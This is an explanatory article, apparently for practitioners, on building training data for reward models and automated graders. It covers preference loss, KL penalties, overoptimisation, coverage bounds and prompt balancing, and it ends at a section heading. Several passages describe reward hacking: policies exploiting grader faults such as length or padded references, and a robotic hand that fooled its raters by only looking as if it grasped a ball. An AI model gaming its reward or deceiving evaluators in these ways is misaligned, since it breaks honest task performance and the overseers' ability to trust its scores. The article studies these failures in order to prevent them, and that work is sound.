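# Designing training data for reward models and automated graders

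## What a learned grader is and how it is trained

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then train them further to give useful and correct answers. In much of this later training, the model answers a prompt, a second model scores the answer, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The model that scores the answers is called the *grader*. Most graders are also trained, on examples that someone had to choose and label, and those choices limit how good the policy can become.

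Some tasks don't need a learned grader, because a short program can run code against its tests or compare a sum with the known result. No such program checks whether a summary is faithful or whether advice is sound, so the standard for those tasks has to come from people.

People are too slow to score everything a system does in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Such systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person reward all of it. Instead they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a model to the answers and used it to score everything else. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions. Contractors typically answered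 a query in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

Human scoring is even less practical for language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, just over a million texts, only to evaluate their graders. A person working at those contractors' pace would need roughly 900 to 1,450 hours, and a page of prose takes longer than four seconds to judge. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also argues that a reward model amortises the cost of human labelling. A limited set of judgements can be used to produce any number of scores, though nearly all of those scores are extrapolations.

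### Three kinds of grader

A *reward model* scores a response with a single number. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. The reward model learns from *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the data were just as useful. The labels can also come from another language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this practice largely to the cost of human annotators.

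A *language-model judge* gives its grade as text. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reproduces a typical prompt instructing the judge to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard their order and length, and end with a verdict for one answer or a tie. An off-the-shelf model can do this with no further training, so the written instructions largely replace the preference pairs used to train a reward model, and a policy can exploit gaps in either. Some developers train models specifically to judge, using examples of judgements and the reasoning behind them.

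A *verifier* decides whether something is correct. An outcome verifier learns from complete solutions, each labeled right or wrong, and doesn't need them to be paired. Because the label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled right. A process verifier learns from a label on every step of the reasoning. Human annotators can supply these labels, but they are expensive. A cheaper method is to sample many continuations from a given step and count how many reach the correct answer, though Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on these estimates are worse than language-model judges at finding the faulty step.

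The boundaries are loose. A model trained on comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions is by construction a reward model, whatever its purpose. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate grader, but the same questions about the pairs arise.

### From comparisons to scores

Preference pairs contain no scores, so a reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the grader gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a labeller prefers A is

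P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 0.5. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted preference for A of 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose B. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. The gradient behind this change is proportional to the probability that the grader gave the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. A pair that the grader already separates by five points in the right direction has a loss below 0.01, so training on it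 barely changes the grader.

Only score differences enter the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the same label equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set zero at the average score of the untrained policy's outputs. When both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can also differ between prompts without affecting the loss. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first answer is better.

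The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that labellers' error rate falls toward zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this was too generous, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice. This lowers the 0.69 above to 0.67 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

Reward models are usually trained for only one pass over the data because they overfit easily. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons did not change the quality of the final outputs, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models of every size did barely better than chance. That threshold is specific to their set-up, and they note that some of their other internal results conflict with the finding that it is the same for large and small models.

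### Optimising against a grader

The simplest method is *best-of-n*. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the grader scores them and the system keeps the top one. The policy's weights never change, but the distribution of what comes out does, and researchers measure the change by the *KL divergence* from the *reference policy*, the model before any optimisation. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the new process makes an output than the old one did, averaged over the new outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

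KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. The last four nats cost sixty times as many samples.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy answers many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it after each batch so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

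reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the penalty for a response that training has made twenty times as likely is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

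β determines how firmly it holds them. The policy that best trades score against penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two responses from before, with scores 0.8 apart and β still at 0.1, the optimised policy favours A over B by a further factor of e^8, about 3,000, even if the 0.8 is the grader's mistake. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the true quality attained at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is suitable for comparing runs of one method but misleading for comparing different methods.

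### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward experiment

*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the grader's score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern recurs across alignment methods and model sizes. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the policy raises its score through features that the grader rewards but its designers do not want.

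Observing any of this requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, which is too expensive to measure directly. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model's scores as the true quality. This *gold* model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained much smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and later fell. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

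The design also shows why a grader's own scores shouldn't be used to choose between graders. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its picks the highest scores, but the gold model rated those picks lowest.

A gold model is also a reward model, with faults of its own. Gao and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to human judgement, for instance because reward models resemble one another. A small grader may make some of the same errors as the gold model, and the experiment can't detect these.

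### Wrong labels and wrong generalisation

In the basic form of the gold-reward experiment, every label is correct because the gold model defines correctness. Any error must therefore come from how the small grader extends those labels to new outputs. In practice, labels can also be wrong, so UK AISI distinguishes *label error*, which comes from the limits of human judgement, from *generalisation error* in the reward model itself.

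Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate generalisation error. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training data, the grader learns to reward length, even though every label is correct. The policy then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

One example of label error is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. It fooled the people watching, so a grader that reproduced their verdicts perfectly would have been wrong. UK AISI suggests modelling such failures in two ways, with a rater who sees only part of the situation or one who has too little time to work through the model's output. Label error can also have more ordinary causes. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier summarisation project liked summaries that copied from the source and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. They trained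 and monitored their own labellers closely and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves.

Chance disagreement of this sort is less harmful than a mistake that most labellers share. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels in a version of their experiment, the best attainable gold reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. Random mistakes average out, but collecting more labels from the same people only reinforces a shared one. Held-out accuracy will not expose it either if the same people labelled the held-out data. When a grader overrates an output, it helps to ask whether the original labellers would have overrated it too. If so, the remedy is better instructions, more time or more expert labellers. If they would have caught the fault, the dataset lacks examples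 of that kind.

### The data decisions in order

Someone building such a dataset makes a series of choices, each of which limits the options for the next. Stiennon and colleagues faced most of these choices in their summarisation project.

1. Where will the optimiser go? Summaries can win favour by being longer, so the researchers kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy learned to write longer summaries anyway, and correcting for length took about five percentage points off its advantage.
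2. Which prompts, and whose responses? Filtering left 123,169 posts. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, the human authors of the posts and several baseline systems.
3. Which responses should meet in a pair? A comparison informs the grader only about the differences between its two members.
4. Which pairs deserve a label, and from whom? The project hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, and published 64,832 comparisons.
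5. What does the grader overrate? The researchers altered summaries, some by hand and some automatically, and looked at how the scores responded.
6. When does the policy's progress call for new data? They alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far.
7. Were the data good enough? The grader's accuracy on held-out pairs is the cheap test. The expensive one is to optimise a policy against the grader and have people judge what it writes, as Stiennon and colleagues did by setting its summaries against the human ones.

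## Working out which outputs an optimiser will reach

A reward model can be accurate on almost everything the reference policy writes and still be a poor training signal for a policy optimised against it. Accuracy on the training distribution is an average weighted by how often each kind of output appears there. Optimisation changes those frequencies, with the largest increases in the outputs the grader scores highest, including any it scores highly by mistake.

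Suppose a grader's only fault is that it gives 2 points too many to answers padded with references that add nothing. These answers make up 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that every answer deserves a score of 0. The grader's mean squared error is then only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. A training set of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 responses, so about 20 pairs include a padded answer, and the grader's handling of them can change its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A held-out set of 2,000 pairs would include about four such pairs, and for a grader that is right 75% of the time, sampling error on a test of that size is about one percentage point.

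Best-of-256 returns a padded answer whenever one appears among the 256 draws, because it outscores everything else. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^256, or 22.6%. KL-penalised training can make padded answers far more common. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e^(2/0.2), about 22,000, which raises the share of padded outputs from 0.1% to about 96%. The average grader score rises by 1.91 points with no gain in true quality. If padding made answers a point worse and the grader still gave them a 2, average true quality would fall by 0.96 points.

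The 96% figure is for the policy that best trades score against penalty, which a run that stops early will not reach. Still, rarity alone offers little protection against a fault. A fault with frequency p in the reference policy appears in more than half of the optimal policy's outputs once the grader overrates it by more than about β log(1/p). This threshold is 1.4 points for a fault that occurs once in a thousand outputs and 2.8 points for one that occurs once in a million.

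### The coverage coefficient

Let μ be the distribution that produced the training responses, often the reference policy itself, and let π be the optimised policy. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which optimisation has raised the probability of any output:

C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y.

In the example C is 0.957/0.001, or about 957. Now let e be the grader's error on an output, its score minus the true one. Then

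(E_π|e|)² ≤ E_π[e²] = E_μ[(π/μ) e²] ≤ C × E_μ[e²].

The first step holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The second rewrites an average over the policy's outputs as a weighted average over the training distribution, and the third replaces every weight with the largest one. Taking square roots gives the change-of-measure bound:

expected error under the policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error under the data).

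For the example this is √(957 × 0.004), or 1.96, against an actual error of 1.91.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the bound also holds with the average ratio over the policy's own outputs, E_π[π/μ], in place of the largest ratio. This version is never looser than the original. Both bounds appear below for the same fault under different optimisers.

| Optimiser | Padded share | Largest ratio | Bound from it | Average ratio | Bound from it | Actual error |
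|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 16 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Best-of-256 | 22.6% | 226 | 0.95 | 52 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 5.2% | 52 | 0.46 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 95.7% | 957 | 1.96 | 915 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The bounds come close to the actual error in the last row because the policy has moved straight towards the grader's one mistake. A policy that moved just as far towards answers the grader scores correctly would have the same coefficient and hardly any error. A large coefficient therefore means that low average error no longer guarantees low error on the policy's outputs, but it doesn't show that harm has occurred.

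Some limits on C can be calculated without knowing the grader. Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely, so the expected error on the outputs it selects is at most √(n × mean squared error). With a mean squared error of 0.004 and n = 256, this bound is 1.01. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, no output becomes more than e^(B/β) times as likely, where B is the range of the grader's scores. With B = 2 and β = 0.2, that factor is about 22,000 and the error bound is 9.4, which is useless when no error exceeds 2.

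Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no method that samples from the reference policy and queries the same grader can avoid the dependence on coverage. If the average ratio between a better policy and the reference is 16 or more, then for any such method there is a true reward, consistent with the grader's measured error, under which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(average ratio × mean squared error). The researchers also ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an open reward model as the grader. Accuracy rose at first and then declined as n grew.

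### What a low average error can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on the data guarantees low *regret*, meaning that the policy earns almost as much true reward as the best possible policy. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic data distributions permit high regret. They show that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its reference.

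The order in which the data and the error target are chosen resolves the conflict. If padded answers make up 0.1% of the data, a builder can keep their overrating below 0.1 points by bringing the mean squared error below 0.00001, which is 400 times lower than in the example. But a builder who settles on an error of 0.004 has no such protection, because a fault ten times rarer that the grader overrates by 6.3 points produces the same error. The KL-penalised policy would then write almost only answers with that fault.

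Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, obtain a guarantee by considering only the policies that KL-penalised training can reach. Their assumptions are these:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and true rewards are bounded.
- The grader's scores lie between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping them.
- The grader's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is at most ε.
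- No policy within 2R′/β nats of the reference policy makes any output more than C times as likely.

The trained policy then falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C√ε, when both are scored by true reward minus the KL penalty.

The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most 2R′/β. The penalty is β times this divergence, so the reference policy incurs none. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference on score minus penalty, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain in average score, which is at most 2R′. Dividing by β gives the limit. In the example, the scores run from 0 to 2. Shifting them to run from −1 to 1 changes nothing, so R′ is 1 and the limit is 10 nats. The policy that pads 96% of its answers is 6.4 nats from the reference, which is within the limit.

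C is outside the square root here because the proof compares two responses, one from the best policy and one from the trained policy, and allows a factor of C for each. With the example's numbers, C√ε is about 60 even before it is multiplied by the unspecified constant, while no error on this scale can exceed 2. The theorem identifies what a builder should control, but the builder could not use it to decide how many responses to buy.

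Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate grader, needs even broader coverage. Song and colleagues prove that it needs the reference policy to cover every possible policy, not only nearby ones. In their example, there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. DPO can fit the data well while giving each of those two slightly too little probability. The remaining probability goes to the third response, which the data don't cover, and the KL divergence from the reference becomes infinite. In a summarisation experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, they added a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. The divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

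### Why a small KL divergence is not good coverage

The weak point in this guarantee is the assumption that C stays moderate for all policies within the KL limit. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when the average ratio is huge. If a policy devotes 1% of its outputs to a text that it has made e^100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, its KL divergence is just under 1 nat, but its average ratio is about 3 × 10^41. Changing only 1% of outputs may do little harm, but with 6.4 nats a policy could devote a third of its outputs to something the reference policy writes once in a billion times. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially in this way, and conjecture that a KL penalty therefore cannot give meaningful guarantees when the data cover only the best policy.

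The same arithmetic explains the 96%. At the optimum, the penalty on each padded answer is 0.2 × log 957, or 1.37 points, and the reward is 2. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak and adds one based on the chi-squared divergence, which amounts to the average ratio apart from constants. If the penalty in the example were 0.2 times the average ratio instead of 0.2 times the KL divergence, padded answers would make up 0.6% of the optimiser's outputs. A rare answer that deserved its 2 points would also be held to 0.6%.

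In theory, their penalty reduces how much the data must cover. With an ordinary optimiser, the number of samples needed for a good result depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might produce. With their penalty, it depends on how well the data cover one good policy, and the trained policy performs comparably to the best policy that the data cover. The choice of optimiser therefore determines how broad the dataset has to be.

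The KL penalty does have one helpful effect on coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that under it a policy covers the optimal policy better as its own value rises. Write J for true reward minus the KL penalty, π* for the policy that maximises J, and R for the largest possible reward. Then

E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ × (J(π*) − J(π)) / β,

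where κ is of the order of e^(2R/β). Samples from a policy that already does well are thus more likely to resemble those of the best policy, which is one argument for collecting data repeatedly as training proceeds. Without the penalty the result fails. If one response is worth slightly more than another, a policy that always gives the second is nearly optimal but never produces the first.

The constant is about 5 × 10^8 for R = 2 and β = 0.2, which is so large that the result can indicate a direction but can't be used for calculation. The result also concerns the outputs that are truly best, and the ones a faulty grader overrates may be very different.

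### What experiments found about the peak

Gao and colleagues provided the first formulas for how far optimisation can go before true quality declines. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted to each grader. The gold score was

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n therefore peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

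They link the two constants to different kinds of error. If the grader's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the real gain from selecting for a high score would be a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, equal to Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), or half if the variances were equal. Such noise lowers a but cannot make the gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, they attribute b mainly to outputs outside the grader's training distribution. They did not test this interpretation of the curves separately.

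Larger graders had smaller values of b. More training data also reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clear law relating dataset size to a and b. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between grader and gold scores. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, but it suggests that the turning point depends more on the grader and its data than on the policy.

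Later work extended the formula to training without a separate grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning version also fits DPO-style methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rates still declined. Smaller models and models held to a smaller KL divergence extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, so a sensible first guess is that an optimiser will change the length of outputs.

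The missing law for dataset size came from Aouad and colleagues four years after the original experiment. In their theory the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits combine here. Moving K nats from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, so the gain cannot exceed the expected lead of the best of that many random draws.

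The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the dataset. The attainable gain grows even more slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. In experiments over that range, the best gold score followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest graders, against 0.803 for √M. Plain log M reached 0.990, so the results for those graders don't distinguish it from √(log M), though tests on larger graders trained on noise-free labels favoured √(log M).

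These figures apply to untargeted data. The theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, and that each response's reward is independent of all the others, so a label on one answer doesn't help in judging a similar one. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy and did not train a policy.

### Covering features instead of outputs

A dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 responses of 50 tokens. If an output counted as covered only when it appeared in the dataset, every optimised policy would be badly covered, and the concept would not help anyone designing training data.

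Graders do generalise, however. They score a new response from features that it shares with others, so what the data need to cover is the set of features. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, define coverage on this basis. They take any two reward functions r and r′ that the grader could represent and ask how much these can differ on one output, given how much they differ on the data:

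D² = max [r(x,y) − r′(x,y)]² / E_data[(r − r′)²].

If the grader can represent the true reward, its squared error on any output is at most D² times its mean squared error on the data.

In the linear case, a response has a list φ of d feature values, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data. Then D² is at most the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which is high for a response that combines features in a direction where the data hardly vary. Suppose there are 20 features, each present (+1) or absent (−1) in half of the data independently of the rest. Each of the roughly one million combinations is equally likely in the data, so a policy that always produced one of them would have a largest ratio of policy probability to data probability of about a million. But φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 20 for every combination. With a mean squared error of 0.004, the bound on the error is 0.28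 using the features and 65 using the probability ratio.

A builder who can choose the data also has control over Σ. *G-optimal design*, a method from the statistics of experiments, picks the mix of examples that minimises the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. Zhao and colleagues note that this reduces D² to the order of d, the number of features, regardless of how many outputs there are.

If the grader has a constant feature and one that marks padding, the largest φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 1 divided by the share of responses that are padded. In the original data this is 1,000, so by this measure too, a rare feature is badly covered. Raising the padded share to 5%, or 1,000 of the 20,000 responses, lowers the value to 20, and the optimal design, in which half the responses are padded, lowers it to 2. The extra examples do not automatically correct the grader, but they make its error count for more in training. At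 a 5% share, the same overrating of 2 points would produce a mean squared error of 0.2 instead of 0.004, so removing it would reduce the training loss far more.

For preference pairs, Zhao and colleagues replace the features with their deviations from the average response to the same prompt. A feature shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out of every comparison, so the grader cannot learn how to value it from such pairs, however many there are.

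Song and colleagues showed this kind of generalisation in a small simulation. They gave 100 responses 16 features each and drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50. Both DPO and training with a separate reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. They then removed the shared features, so that a label on one response carried no information about any other. DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

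All of this depends on the grader having the right features. Suppose the grader can detect that an answer has references but not whether they are relevant. Padded and well-sourced answers then have identical features, so the grader must give them the same score, whatever the labels. If most referenced answers in the data are good, that score will be high. Adding padded examples with correct labels lowers the score for both kinds without separating them. D² can look excellent throughout, because it compares only functions that the grader can represent, and these no longer include the true reward. Fixing this requires a grader that can check the references, either a more capable model or one with access to the sources.

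Real reward models also learn their features during training, so Σ changes as the model trains. φᵀΣ⁻¹φ computed from the model's last layer can suggest which outputs are unlike the training data, but the guarantee for linear models does not apply.

### Forecasting from samples

Often the quickest way to predict which outputs an optimiser will reach is to imitate it without training. Aouad and colleagues weighted each of their 8,192 reference-policy responses per prompt in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the grader's score. The weighted sample approximates the policy that KL-penalised training would produce at that β. If the weights w sum to one and S is the number of samples, S × Σw² estimates that policy's average probability ratio to the reference policy.

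For one prompt in the running example, about eight of 8,192 samples would be padded. With β at 0.2, those eight would carry about 96% of the weight, or about 12% each, and the estimated average ratio would be about 935. Anyone who read the ten responses with the largest weights would notice the padding, which the accuracy test on 2,000 held-out pairs would almost certainly have missed. Repeating the calculation with several values of β shows how the padded responses' share of the weight grows as the penalty weakens.

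The method cannot find outputs that are missing from the reference policy's sample. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has a 92% chance of not appearing in 8,192 draws, but if the grader overrates it by 3 points, it would make up 97% of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 0.2. Pooling samples across prompts helps when the fault is not tied to one prompt, since a million samples spread over 128 prompts would contain about ten cases. Finding rarer faults requires a deliberate search for outputs that the grader overrates, or fresh samples once the policy has begun to move towards them.

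## Choosing the prompts and the sources of responses

In single-turn tasks, optimising the policy changes the responses the grader scores but not the prompts. A builder who knows which prompts the policy will train on can therefore match them in the grader's dataset. Prompts in conversations are harder to match because, from the second turn on, they include the policy's own earlier replies, which change as the policy trains.

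### Real, curated and synthetic prompts

Prompts from real users show what people ask and how often, but they include spam. For *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) assembled 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a site where visitors compare language models' answers to their questions. They also obtained 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. In a random sample of Arena's preference data, only about 5.5% of comparisons would be "expert", meaning that their prompts are sophisticated and specialised.

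Curation can raise that share, but only for needs that someone has thought of. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used two kinds of prompt in Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Annotators compared responses to preset prompts, so that the researchers could see how people disagree about the same responses. They also wrote their own prompts, which brought the data closer to everyday use.

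Synthetic prompts, usually written by a language model, can fill a known gap on demand, but they reflect what the generating model predicts people will ask. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolRM, a family of language-model judges trained to compare tool calls, the structured requests that a language model sends to outside software such as a flight-booking system. Several of the seven public datasets used to build ToolRM consist of synthetic prompts.

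### When a few prompts dominate

Li and colleagues cut the conversations in their seven datasets into 118,750 segments, each ending with one assistant message. One dataset, APIGen, supplied just over half of the segments, and the smallest supplied 1.5%. Since a grader learns by minimising its average loss, a proportional sample would have taught it mainly to judge APIGen tasks.

If each source requires the grader to learn a separate feature, the coverage measure from the previous section, the largest φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, is one divided by the smallest source's share. That is 69 under proportional sampling and 7 if all the sources have equal shares. Equal shares are sensible when the builder doesn't know which prompts the grader will be used on, but they waste labels if, for example, 90% of the policy's prompts will be about code.

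The number of segments is also a poor measure of variety. Two of the datasets supplied about 20,000 segments each, but one covers 26 tools and the other 22,101.

Individual prompts can dominate too, since five responses to one prompt yield up to ten pairs. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as the number of observations divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 pairs provide about as much information for estimating an average as 2,700 independent ones. Spreading the same labelling budget over more prompts usually gives more information.

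### How ToolRM balanced its data

Li and colleagues balanced their pairs by source and by strength of preference, and favoured complex tasks, in five steps.

1. Five models from three families responded to each context. A program compared their tool calls with a recorded correct answer and gave a score from 0 to 1. A single call to the right tool with three of four arguments correct scores 0.75.
2. The researchers dropped contexts where all five responses were perfect, because these left nothing to compare. They also dropped contexts where none was perfect, because they suspected errors in the context or the recorded answer.
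3. They paired responses to the same context that had different scores. The difference measures the strength of the preference.
4. They grouped the pairs by source and by strength, in ten bands, and put the most complex tasks first within each group. Complexity is the number of tool calls plus the number of arguments in the correct answer, and they excluded tasks above 50.
5. They filled the quota from the smallest group upwards, taking all of a small group and dividing what remained evenly among the larger ones.

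To draw 900 pairs from groups of 100, 600 and 2,000, this method takes 100, 400 and 400. Random sampling would take about 33, 200 and 667.

The difficulty filter in step 2 depends heavily on the five models. If each had the same independent chance of a perfect response, the filter would keep 94% of contexts where that chance is 50%, but only 5% where it is 1% or 99%. During training, a policy may learn to solve the very tasks that none of the five models can solve today, and the grader would have no pairs from those tasks.

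The best ToolRM model reached 71.9% accuracy on a test of 2,983 comparisons, up from 57.6% before training. With random instead of balanced sampling, accuracy was 67.2%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without balancing. The random sample also had simpler tasks, with an average complexity of 4.4 instead of 5.8, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of balance from that of difficulty. Complexity may also explain why 30,000 pairs worked better than 40,000, since the method takes the hardest tasks first and a larger sample is therefore easier on average.

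The gain was smaller under mild optimisation. When the trained judge picked the best of 16 responses to each of 823 tasks, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points (about 11 tasks) higher than with the untrained judge.

### The current policy or a pool of models

Responses from the current policy match what the grader will score when training begins, so the coverage coefficient starts at 1. They stop matching once training changes the policy's responses, as it did when padded answers rose from 0.1% to 96%.

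Reweighting the old data is a partial remedy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to examples that the current policy has become more likely to produce. The method outperformed the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks, even when several policy updates passed between retrainings. It requires the probability that the original policy assigned to each response, which a builder often lacks for data gathered from other models. Reweighting also cannot add kinds of responses that are missing from the data.

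Drawing responses from several models adds variety. Suppose the policy pads 0.1% of its answers and supplies a fifth of the responses, while four other models supply the rest. If one of the four pads 5% of its answers and the other three never pad, about 1% of the pool is padded, which is ten times the policy's own rate. If none of the four pads, the share drops to 0.02%, or four responses in 20,000. Pooling does limited harm at the start of training, because anything the policy writes is at most five times rarer in the pool than in its own output.

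That limit disappears when the pool excludes the current policy. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), responses in open datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models, and training on them can degrade performance. Also, if one model in the pool usually writes the better answer, the grader can learn to recognise that model's style instead of judging the answer's quality.

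### Why more models may not give more variety

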